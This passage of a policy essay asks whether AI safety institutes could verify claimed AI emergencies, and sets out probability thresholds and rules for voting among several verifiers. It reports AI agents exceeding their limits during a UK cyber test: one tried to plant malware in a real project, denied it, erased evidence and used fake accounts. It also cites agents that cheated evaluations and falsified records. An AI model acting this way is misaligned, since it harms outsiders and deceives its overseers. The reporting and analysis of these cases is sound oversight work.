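Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In its mission statement, the network (2024) called its members "technical organisations". Its priorities were research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries, and did not include investigating incidents.

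Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* describes this as a sharper focus on national security, though the change may be smaller than it looks, because the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had included both safety and security from the start. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the testing centre that later examined Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order against Fable 5 a year later, complained at the time of the change that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Neither institute was established by its own law, so each government could change its institute's name and purpose without asking the legislature.

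The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network does not appear to have a published budget or permanent staff of its own, so in an emergency it would probably rely on British officials to organize the work.

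China is not a member of the network. If the network concluded that a Chinese model had attacked a European power grid, China could dismiss the finding as the work of the United States and its partners. The network might still persuade countries that had not taken a side, particularly if Kenya's or Singapore's experts had seen the evidence themselves.

### What the joint tests show

In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, experts from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, ability in several languages and tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise compared the safeguards of two models in ten languages. The third, which AISI published in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

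In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

This is useful experience, but in every case the institutes knew in advance which model they would test and could agree on a method. A verifier would have to start with a claim and some logs. None of these exercises was designed to reconstruct an incident, and they provide little evidence of how fast members could work in a crisis.

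The first exercise also shows how honest members could contradict each other. Suppose the British institute tests Model X with a limit of 100 million tokens and finds that it can break into a simulated power grid, while the Japanese institute sets the limit at 2.5 million and finds that it cannot. Both results would be correct, but a minister could quote the first and the developer the second, so members would need to agree on the limits beforehand or publish them beside the results.

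### How the network measures up

| What a verifier needs | What the institutes have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Strong testing teams in at least a few members | Known teams reserved for incidents |
| Access to models | Agreements with major developers | A right to access if a developer refuses |
| Security clearance | Government staff who can work with secret information | A published way to share secrets among all ten members |
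| Power to compel | The European Commission's powers over developers | Similar powers in the UK and US institutes |
| Independence from ministers | Some scientific reputation to protect | Legal protection for the UK and US institutes |
| Round-the-clock cover | AISI's monitoring of its own systems | A known duty team for other people's incidents |
| Joint statements | Shared documents on evaluation methods | A published procedure for agreeing on what happened |

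Staff are the network's main strength. According to AISI (2024), it had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Most governments had almost nobody who could do this work at the time. AISI also publishes free software for analysing transcripts, which smaller institutes could use.

Being part of a government makes it easier to get and use secret evidence. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators have a unique ability to use national security information in their tests. METR, a private nonprofit, would find that information much harder to get.

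AISI's reliance on developers for access is a weakness. It gets advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Developers even let AISI switch off the safeguards against hacking, but they might still refuse to hand over transcripts from the night of an incident. A verifier that relied on voluntary disclosure would tend to receive the evidence that helped the developers. In the invented blackout, Model X's developer would probably send the transcripts quickly because they clear its product. If they showed Model X switching off substations, its lawyers might hold them back for several weeks.

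The lack of independence is at least as serious. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under Alex Sobel's shutdown amendment, AISI could therefore easily end up checking an order signed by its own minister. CAISI was in much the same position over Fable 5. The European Commission's AI Office would have the same conflict if the Commission restricted a model.

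### The UK institute's own incident

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two of its simulated networks, or cyber ranges, one of them new. It ran seven models through them 122 times in total. Staff gave the agents open internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, across 10 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). But The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs were also not fully independent, because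 some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

One Mythos 5 agent caused most of the trouble. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a software project whose name happened to match a keyword. The project led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither developer had any connection to AISI. The agent concluded that if it hid malicious code in one developer's software, an automatic update would carry the code to a machine on the range.

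The agent then submitted a genuine bug fix with a malware installer hidden inside to myNetwork, a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, publicly warned the project's maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, rewrote the submission's history to remove the evidence and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir began to doubt himself until he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the submission. The agent had kept up the attempt for 34 hours.

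AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the first unsanctioned actions had happened the previous Saturday. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and an agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer.

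As at OpenAI, faulty tasks probably made matters worse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so these mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's report but asks why AISI was running such a test, without better monitoring, four days after OpenAI had admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The question is harder to answer because AISI had announced on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

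### What AISI disclosed

AISI published a summary and a 35-page technical report on 4 August, a week after the alert. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack took far longer, but AISI had a smaller incident to explain and held most of the records itself. It also voluntarily disclosed its own mistakes, including the faulty instructions. By the time it published, it had begun searching past tests and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

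It also suspended its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. For two months, the institute with perhaps the best cyber testers in the network could not do some of the work most relevant to verifying a claimed emergency.

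The investigation into why the model behaved this way took until 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of the attack so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Making clear in the summary that the target was a real person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

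This should make a verifier cautious about relying on an agent's written reasoning to establish what it knew. In the original incident, according to Obsolete, the agent first called real-world harm "completely off the table" and later accepted that "the consequences are genuine", but continued the attack. In the simulations, Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to believe that nothing is real.

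Anthropic analysed the incident separately. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are more aware of being tested, in which case they might still attack someone outside a test. Anthropic would prefer the first explanation to be true, while the institute, which had left internet access open, has some reason to emphasize the model's faults. Readers are better off with both analyses, but the organizations that wrote them also shared most of the blame for the incident.

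### Who could have investigated AISI?

An outsider would have struggled to find out that AISI was involved. Demir could see two GitHub accounts defending malicious code, but he did not realize he was arguing with an AI agent. The agent had also registered accounts through services that hid its location. If AISI had kept quiet, most people would probably have blamed an ordinary criminal.

Before publishing, AISI told GitHub and worked with it to notify the users involved and remove what the agent had left on the site. Removing malicious code was sensible, but an organization under investigation should not help remove evidence until someone independent has copied it. GitHub's own copies would be particularly valuable because the agent had rewritten the publicly visible history.

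AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, though they had not settled its scope. METR does not appear to have published one yet. It knows how to do this kind of work, but it has relationships with everyone involved. The Decoder notes that METR works with AISI, and METR also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR has had security problems of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either incident. These incidents do not disqualify METR, but they show that a verifier holding several companies' transcripts would itself be a target.

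Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has the technical skill, but it belongs to the same government as AISI and helped repair AISI's security. Police could have investigated the attempted hacking, though their job would be to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. A parliamentary committee could have questioned AISI's director but would have needed experts to read the transcripts. Another member of the network, such as Canada's institute, might have been the best choice. It would understand the tests and not answer to British ministers, though it might hesitate to embarrass the network's coordinator.

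### Should governments build on the network?

The best argument for using the institutes as verifiers is that they could start with the people they have, while a new board might take years to hire good staff and learn how developers keep their records. AISI's handling of its own incident is also encouraging. It published unflattering facts within a week, although ministers and developers both had reasons to prefer silence.

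The network could also help with evidence held abroad. Australia's institute has had a cooperation agreement with AISI since May 2026 and belongs to the same network as CAISI. If it had known about the Medicare breach in June, it could have asked CAISI to approach OpenAI. But it did not hear about the breach until September, and CAISI could not have forced OpenAI to answer.

Critics can argue that developers could lose trust in AISI. A company that lends it an unreleased model today might hesitate if the same staff could later use what they learned to justify shutting the model down. There is little sign of this so far. After AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 had done, Anthropic said that it was "grateful", and OpenAI stressed the importance of working with outside evaluators, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). But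 neither company faced a government order as a result, so their reactions are weak evidence of how developers would respond to one.

Incident work could also damage the institutes' existing work, because investigators would want the best testers whenever a claim arrived, and new models would go untested in the meantime. I think political direction is a bigger problem than either of these, because a minister can influence a finding with a private phone call, while a developer that withdraws its cooperation does so openly. The other institutes offer some protection, since pressure from one minister does not reach all ten. But the US government has a lot of influence over its partners, and most frontier developers are American.

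### A legal footing for the UK institute

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator under the same department. Developers would need a licence to train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, and the regulator could ban dangerous capabilities. A new AI Security Board could order a model's shutdown. ControlAI notes that the government had already promised to give AISI a statutory basis when it responded to a 2025 plan for the AI industry.

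A statute would make it harder for a minister to abolish AISI or change its purpose. But ControlAI's regulator would be a poor verifier because its staff might have to check whether their own board was right to order a shutdown. It could also end up judging its own tests. The proposal would let the regulator forbid AI systems from reaching outside networks, even with permission, if it considered that unsafe, and AISI gave its agents that permission in July.

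Britain has a more suitable precedent in health care. The body that investigates serious safety failures in England's hospitals began inside the National Health Service in 2017. A 2022 Act made it independent and gave it powers to enter premises and demand documents, but no power to punish anyone. This structure would suit an AI verifier. The body's independence may not last, though, since in 2025 the government announced plans to merge it into the health care regulator.

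### Changes that would make the network usable

Britain could start by creating a separate incident unit inside AISI, before Parliament has time to establish a new body. Parliament would need to give the unit the power to require victims, and any developer that sells AI services in Britain, to preserve and hand over records of an incident. A parliamentary committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the unit's head, who should serve a fixed term and send findings to Parliament and the minister at the same time. To protect developers' trust, the unit should use material from AISI's routine tests only when it bears on the claim under investigation.

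The network would need an agreement covering at least these points:

- each member keeps someone on call who can contact its developers and its cyber agency at any hour;
- a member whose government made the claim can supply evidence but cannot lead the investigation;
- members publish a joint answer to each of the four questions within seven days, and any member can add a dissent;
- each institute chooses an outside reviewer for its own incidents in advance and deposits hashes of its test records with that reviewer every day;
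- members rehearse with an invented incident at least once a year.

Suppose the invented blackout happened in Britain and the minister blamed Model X. On the first night, AISI's incident unit would demand the electricity company's login records and pass them to Canada's institute, which would lead the investigation. The records would clear Model X, and the Canadians could report this by the end of the week. If AISI disagreed under pressure from the minister, Parliament would see both versions before it voted.

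Verification would be much harder if the claim came from Washington. CAISI would be the member closest to the evidence, but Commerce could tell it not to share anything. Model X's developer would have to choose between helping a foreign institute and keeping on good terms with its own government. If it sold Model X in Europe, the European Commission could try to demand the transcripts, though probably not within a week. Without the transcripts, the other members could say only that they had seen no evidence for the claim.

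## Provisional findings: the 2025 Iberian blackout and the 2011 Illinois water pump

A verifier will usually have to report before it has all the evidence, so the wording of its first report matters a lot. Two cases that did not involve AI show what can go wrong. In 2025, people suspected a cyberattack within hours of a blackout across Spain and Portugal, but investigators took nearly 11 months to finish explaining the blackout. In 2011, an intelligence centre in Illinois blamed foreign hackers for a broken water pump, but federal investigators found no evidence of hacking.

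### What Spain did before it knew the cause

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Spain declared an electricity crisis at once under an EU regulation. The test in its national plan was based on how much power had been lost, and the blackout easily met it, so Spain didn't need to know the cause first.

The measures that followed the blackout dealt with its effects, so they made sense whether the cause was a hacker or faulty equipment. La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, describes most of them in *Comparecencia del Presidente del Gobierno* (2025), its transcript of a press conference the next day. A military emergency unit helped people in the worst-hit places, the cabinet released three days of strategic fuel reserves for generators, and the grid ran in a special fail-safe mode.

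A verifier could help by announcing early which measures do not depend on its findings. In the invented blackout, a minister can send generators to hospitals without a finding about Model X, but needs one before closing the developer's data centres.

### How "so far" became "ruled out"

On the day of the blackout, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, offered his country's experience in case the cause was a cyberattack. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, asked him and others to be careful, since it was too early to assert anything.

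The next day, Eduardo Prieto, head of system operation at the grid operator Red Eléctrica, said that "with the analyses we have been able to carry out so far" the company could rule out a cybersecurity incident at its control centre. He called this preliminary. Clark and Weise (2025) quoted him accurately, but their headline, *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*, omitted that the finding was preliminary and covered only the control centre. Red Eléctrica was also investigating itself, although Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out cyberattack* reports that two government agencies had helped and had also found no evidence of an attack.

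Sánchez was more cautious that day, which was about right for a government with one day's evidence. He welcomed the company's statement but would not rule out any hypothesis until government specialists had examined the computer records of Red Eléctrica and the private power companies. He also dismissed rumours that there was conclusive proof of terrorism. A judge at the National Court opened a case on possible computer sabotage.

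On 14 May the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, told parliament that investigators had found no indications of an attack on the system operator, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Spain says no cyberattack on grid operator during blackout*. This finding did not cover the power plants.

The government's full report came on 17 June, 50 days after the blackout. More than 75 experts worked on the cyber side and analysed 133 gigabytes of data, according to Modern Power Systems. The report, published by La Moncloa, is unusually open about their access:

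- Companies supplied information voluntarily, and some of it never arrived.
- Teams visited the grid operator and the power companies' control centres, but for the plants themselves they worked from documents and data.
- Some companies did not keep their logs in one place, or did not log everything investigators wanted.

With those limits, the committee found no sign "in the entities analysed" of an attack that could have caused the blackout. Aagesen, who chaired the committee, told the press more flatly that there was no evidence of a cyberattack as the cause, "neither at the operator nor at the different levels" (La Moncloa, 2025). The headline of Blackburn's (2025) Euronews report, *Spain says April's blackout was caused by multiple technical failures*, was stronger still, ending with "and rules out cyberattack".

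A European panel of grid operators and regulators published a factual report on 3 October that covered the sequence of events and left the root causes for later. Damian Cortinas, who chairs the board of ENTSO-E, the grid operators' association, said nothing in the findings had indicated a cyberattack, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But some plant operators said they had no data on why their plants had stopped. Klaus Kaschnitz, the panel's co-leader, told reporters that "some data simply doesn't exist", and some third parties had refused consent to send theirs, according to Lusa (2025). Spanish power companies also complained that the panel included people from the Spanish grid operator, which they blamed for the blackout. Cortinas replied that the panel needed their expertise and that no single operator could dominate 45 members.

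The final report followed on 20 March 2026. The press slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describe a chain reaction in which high voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more of them. The slides do not mention a cyberattack, but that is weak evidence against one, because the panel's members came from grid operators and energy regulators rather than cybersecurity agencies. The physical explanation is much stronger evidence, since it accounts for the blackout without an attacker. It does not quite rule out an attack, because the Spanish committee had linked one of the early disturbances to the unusual operation of a single plant. A hacker could in principle cause that, but nobody has published evidence that one did.

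### What "no evidence" is worth

Prieto, Sánchez and Aagesen gave no probabilities, so listeners had to guess how strongly "no evidence" counted against an attack. As with a failed capability test, that depends on how likely the search was to find an attack if there had been one.

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10 percent chance that an attack occurred (the numbers here are invented). If their search would find traces of 60 percent of such attacks, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If it would find traces of 95 percent, the chance falls to about half a percent. Missing logs and reliance on voluntary access reduce the share of attacks a search would detect, so a verifier that reports finding nothing should also report where it could not look.

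### The Illinois water pump

On 10 November 2011 the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center issued a short report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". According to The Washington Times (2011), the centre reported that hackers with a Russian internet address had burned out a pump at the Curran-Gardner water district in Springfield. The centre was one of 72 US "fusion centers", which collect security information from local bodies such as water companies and vary in how they work, according to the magazine CIO.

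The pump had failed, and the control system's records did contain a login from Russia. But the centre only assumed that the login came from a stranger, that the stranger had stolen a password from the control system's supplier, and that the login was connected to the pump's failure.

Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system, told reporters at the end of November that he had logged in from Russia with his own account in June, five months before the pump failed. He was on holiday there with his family when the water district asked him to look at some data. He said a single phone call would have cleared this up.

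The claim spread quickly. Joe Weiss, a control-system security expert, described the report on his blog, and news outlets presented the incident as the first successful cyberattack of its kind on a public utility, according to Krebs on Security. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs* also reported a fear that the supposed theft from the supplier might have given hackers passwords for its other customers.

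The Department of Homeland Security received the Illinois reports on 16 November and examined a computer log. On 22 November it announced with the FBI that they had found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen passwords or malicious traffic from Russia. In the statement, quoted in Nextgov's *DHS Finds No Evidence Hackers Penetrated Illinois Water Plant* (2011), they blamed "raw, unconfirmed data" leaked to the media. The leak explains why the mistake spread, but the report was already wrong before it leaked, and its title stated a guess as fact.

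The centre could instead have written something like: "A pump has failed. In June somebody logged in from a Russian address using a contractor's account. We have not yet asked the contractor about it." Readers would then have known that the next step was to ask the contractor.

### Putting numbers on the four questions

Intelligence agencies already have rules for this kind of writing. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, apply to all US intelligence agencies. (ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence.) They tell analysts to separate what a source shows from what the analyst concludes, name important gaps, consider other explanations and explain any change from an earlier judgment. Analysts must also choose their probability words from a fixed scale:

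| Words | Alternative words | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. On the first night of a blackout, an investigator might think a human intruder is likely only because most intruders are human, and have low confidence because one log could change the answer. The directive bars analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. It never defines the confidence levels, though, so a verifier would do better to describe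 its evidence.

The bands are also too wide for some decisions. "Almost no chance" covers 1 percent and 5 percent, and a small precaution might be worth taking at 5 percent but not at 1 percent. Giving the number next to the phrase solves this.

### A model statement and its revision

In the invented blackout, suppose the substations started switching off at 2 a.m. on Wednesday. Twelve hours later the verifier has the electricity company's login records but not the developer's transcripts. It could publish this:

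> **Provisional finding, Wednesday, 2 p.m.** Unauthorized commands almost certainly caused the outage (98%), and the attacker can very likely still switch off substations (90%). A person was very likely directing the attack (94%). It is unlikely that an AI system sent the commands (25%), and very unlikely that the system was Model X (10%). The commands came from the account of an employee who says he was asleep. His password still works, and we have told the company to change it. The company's maintenance agent, which runs on Model X, used a different account and sent unusually heavy traffic that night. We have not found the computer that the attacker used or seen Model X's transcripts, which the developer has promised by Friday. A transcript containing commands to a substation would sharply raise our figure for Model X. We will publish the next update on Thursday at 2 p.m.

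The 10 percent chance that Model X sent the commands cannot exceed the 25 percent chance that any AI system sent them, because Model X is an AI system. Without the two opening sentences, a minister could quote the 90 percent as the chance that a rogue AI is still attacking.

By Sunday the verifier has the transcripts:

> **Revised finding, Sunday, 2 p.m.**
>
> A person attacked the grid using a stolen password. We have found no evidence connecting Model X with the attack.
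>
> *New evidence:* Model X's transcripts match the company's logs and show only routine maintenance. The attacker's commands contain typing errors and long pauses. The company changed the password on Wednesday evening.
>
> *Conclusions:*
>
> 1. Unauthorized commands caused the outage: almost certain (99%, was 98%).
> 2. An AI system sent them: almost no chance (3%, was 25%).
> 3. That system was Model X: almost no chance (1%, was 10%). A person was directing the attack: almost certain (99%, was 94%).
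> 4. The attacker can still switch off substations: very unlikely (10%, was 90%).
>
> *Correction:* On Wednesday we described the maintenance agent's traffic as unusually heavy because we had compared it with the wrong week. It was normal for a maintenance night.
>
> *Remaining gaps:* We have not identified the attacker or checked every machine for another way in.
>
> *Next update:* Wednesday, 2 p.m.

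Publishing Wednesday's figures beside the new ones makes it harder for anyone to keep quoting the old ones. A verifier should expect to revise its findings, since even METR and Redwood didn't learn that agents had falsified records until their third visit to OpenAI.

### How sure is sure enough?

A government still has to decide what to do with a 10 percent chance. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C the cost of acting on a false claim, and H the net harm prevented by acting on a true one. Acting is better than doing nothing when

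pH > (1 − p)C,

which means that p must be higher than

p* = C / (C + H).

When an order does the same harm whether or not the claim is true, this rule gives the same answer as the simpler one used earlier for shutdown orders. It also works when an order based on a false claim does more harm, for example because a leader uses the claim to weaken opponents.

The table uses invented figures to compare two orders. The first suspends the electricity company's own access to Model X for a day. The second closes all the developer's data centres and lets the government monitor all network traffic for a month.

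| | C | H | p* | Wednesday (10%) | Sunday (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one customer | £2 million | £98 million | 2% | Act | Lift the order |
| Sweeping powers | £3 billion | £1 billion | 75% | Do not act | Do not act |

The same finding supports the narrow order on Wednesday and its removal on Sunday, but never comes close to supporting the sweeping one. The table even overstates the case for the sweeping powers. They would prevent £1 billion of harm only if Model X were also attacking through other customers' accounts, which is less likely than the 10 percent. H should also include only the harm that a milder order would not prevent. If suspending a dozen suspicious accounts prevented £900 million of the £1 billion, H would fall to £100 million and the threshold would rise to 97 percent.

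These estimates don't have to be precise. Even if the verifier could only narrow the chance on Wednesday to between 3 and 20 percent, neither decision would change.

### The cost of waiting

The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but a government can often wait for a better answer. Suppose a one-day check would settle the question, and let w be the preventable harm that happens during that day if the claim is true. Waiting is better than acting at once when

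pw < (1 − p)C.

For the narrow order on Wednesday, the government should therefore wait only if the delay would cost less than £18 million. Another night of blackouts could easily cost more, so the government should suspend the account first and check afterwards.

For the sweeping powers, waiting is usually better even when the claim looks strong. An 80 percent probability that the claim is true is above the 75 percent threshold, but a day's check is still worthwhile unless the delay would lose more than £750 million of the £1 billion the powers could save. A real check can be wrong, which makes waiting somewhat less valuable than this calculation suggests, while an order to preserve evidence makes it more valuable.

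A claimant can exploit the formula by exaggerating H. If a minister says the attack could do £1 trillion of damage, p* for the sweeping powers drops to 0.3 percent, and almost any rumour would be enough to justify them. Part of the remedy is to raise the £3 billion, which is then probably too low, since powers on that scale could do lasting damage to a democracy. Somebody other than the claimant should estimate both numbers. Legislators could also fix a threshold for each kind of order before anyone knows whose claim it will affect.

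### If leaders ignore the numbers

A sceptic could object that none of this matters because politicians ignore stated uncertainty, and the Spanish case gives that objection some support. The committee's report carefully limited its claims, but the minister's press conference and the headlines left those limits out, even though nobody there was trying to seize power. A minister who wanted to close Model X's data centres would have much more reason to omit inconvenient figures.

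A verifier cannot make a leader weigh probabilities, but the law can make it harder to leave them out of a decision. The law could require any order to quote the verifier's latest figures in full and explain why they were high enough to justify it. It could also give the verifier the right to correct a minister in public on the same day. Where an order lapses unless the verifier confirms it, the law could state the required confidence as a number. Even if a minister had ignored the figures, members of parliament and judges could then compare them with the minister's reasons.

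Outsiders could also judge the verifier's accuracy if it stated its confidence as probabilities. If it gives each of 20 statements a 90 percent chance of being true, about 18 should turn out to be true. Real AI emergencies will hopefully be too rare for a fair test, so the verifier should practise on invented incidents and publish its score.

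## One verifier or several: the cases compared

The table lists eight claims about AI from the earlier sections. An outside finding here means one made by someone other than the claimant, the victim or the AI's developer. Days are counted from the date of the claim.

| Case | Who made the claim | Who held the evidence | Who else checked it | Days to first outside finding | What stayed unchecked |
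|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 restrictions | US Commerce Department | Amazon, Anthropic and the government | CAISI, part of the same department | None published | Whether the jailbreak added real danger |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Anthropic and the victims | Nobody, publicly | None published | Claude's share of the work; the link to China |
| Ransomware paper | Siegel and colleagues | Mostly public sources | Security researchers | About 180 | How much ransomware does involve AI |
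| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | OpenAI, with some logs at Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | 36 | Whether the danger was over |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI and Services Australia | Services Australia, the victim | None published | The agent's instructions; whether it kept copies |
| German wiki | Two volunteer researchers | The public wiki and OpenAI | OpenAI, which confirmed its role a day later | 0, since outsiders made the claim | Which model it was; its instructions |
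| Visa forms | Anthropic | Anthropic and the State Department | The State Department, the victim | None published | The instructions; whether the activity had stopped |
| AISI's own test | AISI | AISI and GitHub | Anthropic, which built the main model | None published | Whether AISI's account was complete |

Outsiders produced a finding in only three of the eight cases. For the wiki and the ransomware paper, they worked from material anyone could read. METR and Redwood are the only outsiders in the table known to have studied a developer's private records. They needed OpenAI's permission, and eight of the 36 days had passed before they agreed on terms.

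Victims were sometimes faster, but they could confirm only their own part of the incident. For example, Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal within days, but it could not confirm what OpenAI had told the agent to do. No outsider publicly established that the danger was over in any of these cases. The wiki researchers came closest, because the edit history showed that the agents had stopped editing the wiki, but the agents had also used other sites.

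The claims about the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare portal, the visa forms and AISI's test were all confessions, which people rarely invent. A government used a claim to restrict a model only in the Fable 5 case. A verifier is mainly for that situation, so the other seven cases probably make verification look easier than it would be in an emergency.

The ransomware paper shows the risk of judging a claim by how many sources repeat it. Each article that repeated the paper's figure looked like further support, but they all relied on the same flawed count. Agreement among three verifiers would be similarly weak evidence if they had all read the same falsified transcript.

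### What each arrangement offers

A single body could call the developer once, send one order to preserve evidence, keep secret intelligence in one room and publish one answer. Three bodies would send three sets of requests to people who were busy trying to stop an attack. They might also contradict each other in public. Each one adds a place from which secrets could leak. If each had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak during an investigation, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 percent. (All the figures in these calculations are invented.)

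Using several verifiers may add little delay if the result doesn't have to wait for the last one. If each of three verifiers has a 70 percent chance of finishing within seven days, at least two will finish in time 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than one verifier alone, though those two must also agree. All three will finish in time only 34 percent of the time. These figures assume that the verifiers' delays are independent. If all three are waiting for the same developer's transcripts, having more verifiers doesn't help.

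The main reason to have several is that one of them may be wrong, or may be working for the claimant.

### Voting rules and shared errors

Suppose each verifier confirms 10 percent of false claims and recognizes 90 percent of real emergencies. If three verifiers make mistakes independently, exactly two will confirm a false claim with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent. All three will do so with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. A majority therefore confirms a false claim 2.8 percent of the time.

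If there is also a 5 percent chance that shared evidence misleads all three verifiers at once, the majority's error rate rises from 2.8 percent to about 7.7 percent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028).

| Who must confirm | False claims confirmed, independent errors | False claims confirmed, with the 5% shared error | Real emergencies confirmed, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single verifier | 10% | 14.5% | 90% |
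| Any one of three | 27% | 31% | 99.9% |
| A majority of three | 2.8% | 7.7% | 97% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.1% | 73% |
| A majority of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 99% |

Requiring all three verifiers to agree gives the best protection against false claims, but it would miss more than a quarter of real emergencies. A country with three verifiers is roughly following the "any one of three" rule if it lets the minister quote whichever one agrees. If the verifiers' errors are independent, that country would have less protection against false claims than it would with only one verifier.

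If the claimant captures one of three verifiers and it confirms every claim, a majority rule confirms a false claim whenever at least one of the other two makes a mistake, which happens 19 percent of the time. A single verifier would confirm a false claim 10 percent of the time if honest and 100 percent of the time if captured. Requiring all three verifiers to agree would reduce the 19 percent to 1 percent. But a developer could also capture a verifier and have it reject every claim. A unanimity rule would then prevent any real emergency from being confirmed, while a majority rule would still confirm 81 percent of them. If nobody knows in advance who will try to capture a verifier, a majority rule is safer.

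The calculation also shows that, beyond a few verifiers, separate sources of evidence matter more than the number of verifiers. Going from one verifier to three is clearly worthwhile, since it cuts the error rate from 14.5 to 7.7 percent even with the shared error. Adding two more only reduces it to 5.8 percent, and no number of verifiers can bring it below 5 percent unless the shared error falls. Keeping three verifiers and halving the shared error reduces it to 5.2 percent.

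In the invented blackout, one team could start with the electricity company's logs, another with the developer's transcripts, and a third with a cloud provider's network and compute records. Each would write down its answer before seeing the others' evidence. But each team would see less evidence and so make more mistakes. If this removed the shared error completely but raised each team's own error rate to 15 percent, a majority would be wrong 6.1 percent of the time, still less than 7.7 percent. The advantage disappears if each team's error rate rises above about 17 percent. It seems best to keep the teams apart for the first day or two before they exchange everything.

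Verifiers can also make the same errors because they rely on the same people or tools. If three verifiers all had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, as METR and Redwood did, they might all miss the same deception. Three boards whose members owe their jobs and budgets to the same president would not be very independent of each other.

### Three designs

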